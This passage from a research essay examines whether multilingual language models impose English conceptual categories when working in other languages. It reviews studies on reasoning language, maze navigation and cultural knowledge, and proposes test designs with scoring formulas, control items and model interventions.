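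- *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave a model German questions with German documents to consult. Better division of the documents into sections reduced the cost of reasoning in German, but English reasoning remained at least as accurate.

Jinnai's result is surprising because reasoning in English can make local knowledge harder to retrieve. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) found this effect for Chinese, Korean and Arabic questions.

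Developers could also choose the language separately for each question. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English or in both. The models had to choose an option immediately, so any reasoning was internal. The table gives the percentage correct for the two languages with the fewest resources, Urdu and Yoruba.

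| Model and test | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, reading | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reading | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, knowledge and reasoning | 23.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, knowledge and reasoning | 28.6 | 35.9 | 44.6 |

No approach worked best in every case. Adding English to the original text sometimes made a model abandon a correct answer and could also make it too confident. Llama's reading scores are puzzling, because a question translated fully into English should be about equally hard whichever language it came from, and Llama scored 82 per cent on those from better-resourced languages. The averages may include questions that the researchers only partly translated.

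Mitra and Agrawal therefore built a system that starts with the original language and adds English only when the model's prediction seems unreliable. They report accuracy gains of 25 to 37.7 per cent in low-resource languages.

Most of these experiments used models with downloadable weights, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of reasoning languages for the leading models of late 2026. The drawbacks may well be smaller in those models, since they are much stronger overall.

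### The same mazes in English and Icelandic

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight commercial models on identical mazes in English and Icelandic. At each step, the models received their coordinates, the goal's position, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and a record of where they had been, but no picture of the maze. They then chose to go north, south, east or west. The table shows the largest maze size at which each model solved at least one of five mazes.

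| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 × 12 | 8 × 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 × 11 | 8 × 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 × 11 | 8 × 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 × 8 | 7 × 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 |
| o3 | At least 15 × 15 | At least 15 × 15 |

Einarsson concludes that models' spatial reasoning depends on patterns in language. But the results show that the models performed worse outside English, not that they imposed English categories, because the instructions used the same four directions in both languages and every failure came from returning to the same cell too many times. The drop also varied between models. The overall difference between the languages was statistically significant, but no individual model's difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, did equally well in both languages and solved a 30 × 30 maze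 in each. All the models tested are now old.

### Three tickets or two

A question can also depend on a distinction that English does not mark, such as the one between Tamil's two words for "we". Suppose Kavya and Meena meet Ravi at a bus station. Kavya tells him in Tamil, "We are taking the next bus to Madurai," and a user asks a model how many tickets they need. The answer is three if Kavya used *naam*, which includes Ravi, and two if she used *naangal*, which excludes him.

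Arguably, reasoning in English is harmless even here. The Tamil word remains in the text, and the model can use it at every later step. English can also express the distinction with extra words, as in "we, but not you", so a model that interprets *naangal* correctly can write that Ravi is staying behind. Apart from translation errors, the evidence supports this argument for school mathematics, where the answer is the same in every language. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which used school-test questions in 43 languages, two models did at least as well on machine translations as on human ones, so machine translation seems to preserve what is needed to answer ordinary exam questions.

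The opposing argument is that English makes the distinction easy to leave out. A model might begin by writing "they are taking the next bus", count everyone at the station and never return to the pronoun. Slobin's idea of thinking for speaking applies quite directly, because written reasoning is a use of language and English does not require the writer to decide whether "we" includes Ravi. The model's answer would then be wrong because of a difference between English and Tamil, even if its arithmetic was correct.

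There is little evidence about how often reasoning in English leads to wrong answers, partly because some of the relevant questions are hard to translate for a comparison. *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning questions written by native speakers, includes English translations of its questions about mathematics and cultural traditions. Annotators could not reliably translate the questions based on wordplay or the workings of a particular language, so the comparison with English excludes the questions that reasoning in English would be most likely to get wrong.

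## How to test whether English categories are being imposed

Anyone who wants to test a model for imposition first has to choose a distinction. A finding about people makes a good basis for a test if it meets four criteria:

1. The two languages differ in a way that linguists have documented.
2. Norms exist, meaning that researchers know how often native speakers choose each category in comparable cases.
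3. English predicts a specific wrong answer, so that its influence looks different from an ordinary mistake.
4. The difference appears in what people say or choose, and not only in how fast they respond.

The fourth criterion excludes a lot of research. Athanasopoulos and Bylund (2020) point out in *Whorf in the Wild* that evidence for linguistic relativity comes mostly from laboratory methods and that little is known about its effects on everyday behaviour. Reaction times also have no clear equivalent in a language model, which sends every token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard.

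Lucy (2014), in *Methodological approaches in the study of linguistic relativity*, describes a finding that could be adapted to test a model. The English word "candle" implies a certain shape. In Yucatec, a Mayan language of Mexico, the equivalent noun is closer to "wax", and speakers who count candles have to add a word meaning roughly "long and thin". Researchers showed people a plastic comb with a handle and asked whether it was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. With stable objects like these, Yucatec speakers chose the same material more than two and a half times as often as English speakers did. With malleable things, whose nouns don't imply a shape in either language, the two groups did not differ reliably. Japanese nouns work much like Yucatec ones, and Japanese speakers gave similar answers. Japanese would be more practical for testing a model because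 it has far more text.

### Time in Mandarin and English

The best-known research on how Mandarin and English speakers think about time would be a much worse test. English speakers mostly describe time in horizontal terms, as in "the good times ahead". Mandarin speakers do this too, but they also use vertical terms. For example, *shàng ge yuè* ("last month") contains the word for "up", and *xià ge yuè* ("next month") contains the word for "down".

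*Does Language Shape Thought?* (Boroditsky, 2001) tested 26 native speakers of English and 20 of Mandarin, all in English. Participants answered two questions about objects arranged horizontally or vertically, then judged a statement such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers took 2,347 milliseconds to judge it after vertical arrangements and 2,503 after horizontal ones, while English speakers were faster after horizontal ones. In another experiment, 70 English speakers briefly practised sentences such as "Monday is above Tuesday" and were then faster after vertical arrangements, as the Mandarin speakers had been.

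Other researchers could not reproduce the main result. *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?* (Chen, 2007) reported four failed attempts to reproduce it, and *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity* (January and Kako, 2007) reported six. *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English* (Tse and Altarriba, 2008) found that both groups were faster after vertical arrangements.

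Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011), in *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, acknowledged that the task had given inconsistent results, including in their own laboratory. They replaced it with one in which people saw two photographs, for example of Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed a key to say whether the second was earlier or later. When one key was above the other, Mandarin speakers were 170 milliseconds faster if the upper key meant "earlier". English speakers showed no such difference. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental Representations of Time in English Monolinguals, Mandarin Monolinguals, and Mandarin–English Bilinguals*, also found a difference on the vertical axis in people who knew only one language. But a 2013 review, *Do mandarin and English speakers think about time differently?*, described the evidence for a categorical difference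 as weak, because results varied with the task, the language of the instructions and the place of testing.

Even if the effect is real, it meets few of the criteria. The languages differ mainly in how often their speakers use vertical terms, and Yang and colleagues cite a count in which only about 20 per cent of Mandarin's spatial metaphors for time were vertical. Imposing the English pattern also wouldn't produce a specific wrong answer, since March comes before April on either axis and a model that uses a horizontal term may be writing good Mandarin. Most of the evidence is reaction times, though there are some data on choices. In earlier work that Boroditsky and colleagues cite, Mandarin speakers arranged pictures of events vertically 30 per cent of the time and English speakers never did, so even Mandarin speakers usually chose another arrangement.

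Several other findings are more suitable:

| Finding | Documented difference | Native norms | Specific English error | Appears in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa "in front of" and "behind" | Yes | Not for the pictures shown to models | Yes | Yes |
| The two Russian blues | Yes | Yes | Partly: no stable boundary | Yes |
| Turkish -DI and -mIş | Yes, though linguists dispute what -DI means | Yes | Yes: too much -DI | Yes |
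| Vertical time in Mandarin | Mainly in frequency | Few | No | Partly |
| Adjectives for bridges in German and Spanish | No: replications failed | No | No | Not reliably |

### Measuring the move towards English

Suppose researchers have written a large set of questions, each with two possible answers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Native speakers choose the category that their language favours 80 per cent of the time. Somebody who followed the English rule would choose it 20 per cent of the time, and the model chooses it 35 per cent of the time. The share of the gap that the model has moved towards English is

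I = (N − M) / (N − E) = (80 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.75

Here N is the figure for native speakers, M for the model and E for the English rule. A score of 0 means that the model's choices match those of native speakers, and a score of 1 means that they follow the English rule.

A model that guessed at random would choose the native category 50 per cent of the time and score (80 − 50) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, the same as a model that had moved halfway to English. To distinguish the two, researchers need control items, on which both languages lead to the same answer. In a test of Hausa "in front of" and "behind", questions about left and right would work, because Hausa and English speakers use those words in the same way.

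Suppose that speakers of both languages choose the expected answer to the control items 90 per cent of the time. Four invented models show how the controls change the interpretation:

| Model | Native category on test items | Expected answer on control items | Score I | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 90% | 0.75 | Imposition |
| B | 35% | 70% | 0.75 | Half guessing, half following English |
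| C | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Guessing |
| D | 50% | 90% | 0.5 | A mixture of both conventions |

Researchers can separate Model B's answers into guesses and real choices. If it guesses on a fraction q of the items, its control result is 90(1 − q) + 50q = 70, so q is 0.5. On the test items, guesses then contribute 25 of its 35 percentage points. The other half of its answers contribute only 10 points, so they favour the native category 20 per cent of the time, as the English rule predicts. Guessing partly hid the imposition by raising the overall figure to 35 per cent. This calculation works only if the model guesses equally often on both kinds of item, so the control items should be about as difficult as the test items. Researchers should also vary the order of the options, in case a model prefers the first.

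The percentage for a model has to come from many different questions, because asking the same question repeatedly adds little. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychological experiments. When it repeated questions, Claude Opus's answers varied only 10 per cent as much as people's, and GPT-5.2's varied 72 per cent as much. This lack of variation can also distort the score. A model that always gave the native speakers' most common answer would choose the native category 100 per cent of the time and score −0.33, even though it would be no more native than the speakers. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers would reduce this problem.

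The score is also unreliable when the figures for the two languages are close together. For arranging pictures of events, where the figures are 30 and 0 per cent, a chance error of 6 points in the model's result would change the score by 0.2. In the invented example, the same error would change the score by only 0.1.

### Other sources of error

Native speakers should write the questions, because a translated question can already contain the English category. Boroditsky raised a similar problem with experiments on people, where the word for "same" may be closer to "identical" in one language and to "similar in structure" in another. Lucy and colleagues tried several Yucatec versions of "more like" and found that some pushed people towards shape or material. They kept two that did not, one of which means roughly "its twin". For tests of models, a separate group of native speakers should answer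 the finished questions to provide the norms. Researchers can also present the same facts as structured text, as Pan and colleagues did, to check whether a model fails at spatial reasoning or at understanding the sentences.

Including a third language helps to establish that errors come from English in particular. CALQUE found that, in Japanese, constructions borrowed from English misled models more than constructions borrowed from other languages did. In Hausa, a model influenced by English would swap "in front of" and "behind". A model influenced by Tamil would also swap left and right, and a confused model would make both mistakes at similar rates. But Spanish speakers use the same convention as English speakers, so this test could not tell English influence from Spanish influence. Separating those two would require another distinction on which English and Spanish differ.

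Researchers should also vary the input language and the reasoning language separately, since the reasoning language had the larger effect on models' verdicts in the English and Chinese dilemma experiment. The language of the rest of the prompt matters too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) left mathematics problems in their original languages but changed the worked examples and the cue for the answer to English. One model, GLM-Z1, became 6.5 percentage points more accurate, but the share of its responses in the language of the problem fell by 77 points. When the researchers also explicitly told it to answer in that language, it did so in 97 per cent of its responses and remained more accurate than with the original prompt. Researchers testing for imposed categories should therefore check that the model used the intended languages.

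Finally, the items should be new, because models' training data contains the literature on linguistic relativity, including the famous experiment on Russian words for blue. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models English items from four standard questionnaires, including one on moral foundations. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which trait each item measured. Many could also choose answers that produced a requested result.

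Rewording old items only partly solves the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that paraphrasing reduces the effect of word-for-word memorisation, but that only new material can expose memorisation that does not depend on exact wording. Memorisation may be less of a problem with less famous experiments. Wu and colleagues showed models the anonymised materials of 175 experiments. The best model named the exact source paper for 29, and recognising a paper was not significantly related to how closely a model's answers matched people's.

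### Subtracting general proficiency

Control items separate the imposition of English categories from a model's weakness in a single language. In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues used a similar subtraction to compare languages, asking whether models have better access to local cultural knowledge in English or in the local language. A model may know more about Greek customs when asked in Greek, yet score lower than in English because its Greek is weaker.

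The researchers tested about 80 models in 13 locales, each with its own language. They used questions that depended on local culture and questions that did not, and asked both kinds in English and in the local language. Because the two sets could differ in difficulty, they estimated a model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, on a common scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They then calculated three gaps:

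GlobalGap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural questions, local language) − θ(cultural questions, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much weaker the model is in the local language. Subtracting it from LocalGap should leave any advantage the local language gives for cultural knowledge.

| Languages, from fewest to most resources | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
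|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive in the main comparison. With a gap of that size, a model that would answer a general question correctly 50 per cent of the time in English would do so only 31 per cent of the time in the local language. Yet KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and locale. Leading commercial models, whose general disadvantage was small, usually did better on cultural questions in the local language even before the subtraction.

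Translation could explain part of this result. The general questions were translated from an English test, whereas the cultural questions came from local sources and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Suppose a model scores p lower in the local language, translating a question lowers the score by a further t, and the local language gives no knowledge advantage. Then GlobalGap is −p − t and LocalGap is −p + t, so KnowledgeGap is still positive, at 2t. Zhang and colleagues assumed that translation does not change a question's difficulty. They had native speakers remove poor translations, which should make t small but not necessarily zero.

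The study covers only multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and a model can know a great deal about Korean holidays while describing space as English speakers do. But researchers could adapt its formula to categories. They would ask which words a Hausa speaker would use for a scene, once in Hausa and once in English with the Hausa convention explained, and do the same with control items:

CategoryGap = [θ(test, Hausa) − θ(test, English)] − [θ(control, Hausa) − θ(control, English)]

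A clearly negative result would mean the model can apply the Hausa convention when someone explains it, but fails to apply it in Hausa more often than its general weakness in the language would predict.

### Changing the model

To find out where the English influence comes from, researchers have to change something in the model or its training and see whether the model then uses native categories more often. Even a careful comparison of answers cannot show the source.

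One option is to intervene on the shared space. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* did this with facts, separating a component common to all the languages from a remainder specific to each. Removing the common component made the model forget a fact in every language, while removing one language's remainder had a strong effect only in that language. To test categories, researchers could shift a model's middle-layer vectors away from English while it answers in Hausa, then count how often it uses "in front of" as Hausa speakers do.

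Such an intervention needs its own controls. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) checked whether changes aimed at one grammatical construction also affected unrelated ones, which they should not. Similarly, shifting the vectors should change answers about front and back but not answers about left and right.

Punglia and colleagues estimated which part of a model's vectors carried information about language and removed it completely, but a simple classifier could still identify the language from the rest more than 99.7 per cent of the time. An intervention that has no effect on categories may therefore have missed most of the English influence. They also found that the intervention that most improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics, from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent, reduced the share of responses in the right language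 from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 per cent. A test of categories should therefore count only native choices expressed in the test language.

The other option is to train matched models with different shares of English. Mukherjee and colleagues provide a template with their small bilingual models, though they measured the positions of concepts and not the models' choices. A test of imposition would train every model on the same text in the language under study and vary how much of the remaining text is English. The language that replaces English should draw the distinction differently from English, which rules out Spanish for a test of Hausa "in front of".

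Researchers could combine this with the comparison of native and translated training text by training four kinds of model, with either much or little English and either native or translated text in the language under study. Japanese, Russian or Turkish would be more practical than Hausa. The models could be small, as long as they do well on the control items.

### What the results would mean

| Result | English shapes the shared space | The space belongs to no language | English enters through text, tokenisers and phrasing |
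|---|---|---|---|
| More English in training reduces native choices, even when the other language's text is all native | Supports | Counts against | Cannot be the whole explanation |
| Translated text reduces native choices, but the share of English makes no difference | Counts against English's share as the cause | Compatible | Supports |
| Shifting middle-layer vectors away from English increases native choices and leaves control items unchanged | Supports | Counts against | Compatible, if translated text shaped those vectors |
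| Native choices fall only when the model reasons in English | Counts against | Compatible | Supports, with written reasoning as the route |
| Test and control items suffer equally | No support | Compatible | Supports a role for tokenisers, but not for imposed categories |
| The model chooses as native speakers do in every condition | Counts against | Supports | Counts against an effect on categories |

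Some results could support two views at once, because one view is about where English categories are located in a model and the other is about how they got there. If a model learned Turkish mainly from translations, those translations could have made its Turkish concepts more like English ones. Shifting the middle-layer vectors would then restore native choices, which would show that the English influence is in the shared space. Training on native text would also restore them, which would show that the influence came from translated text.
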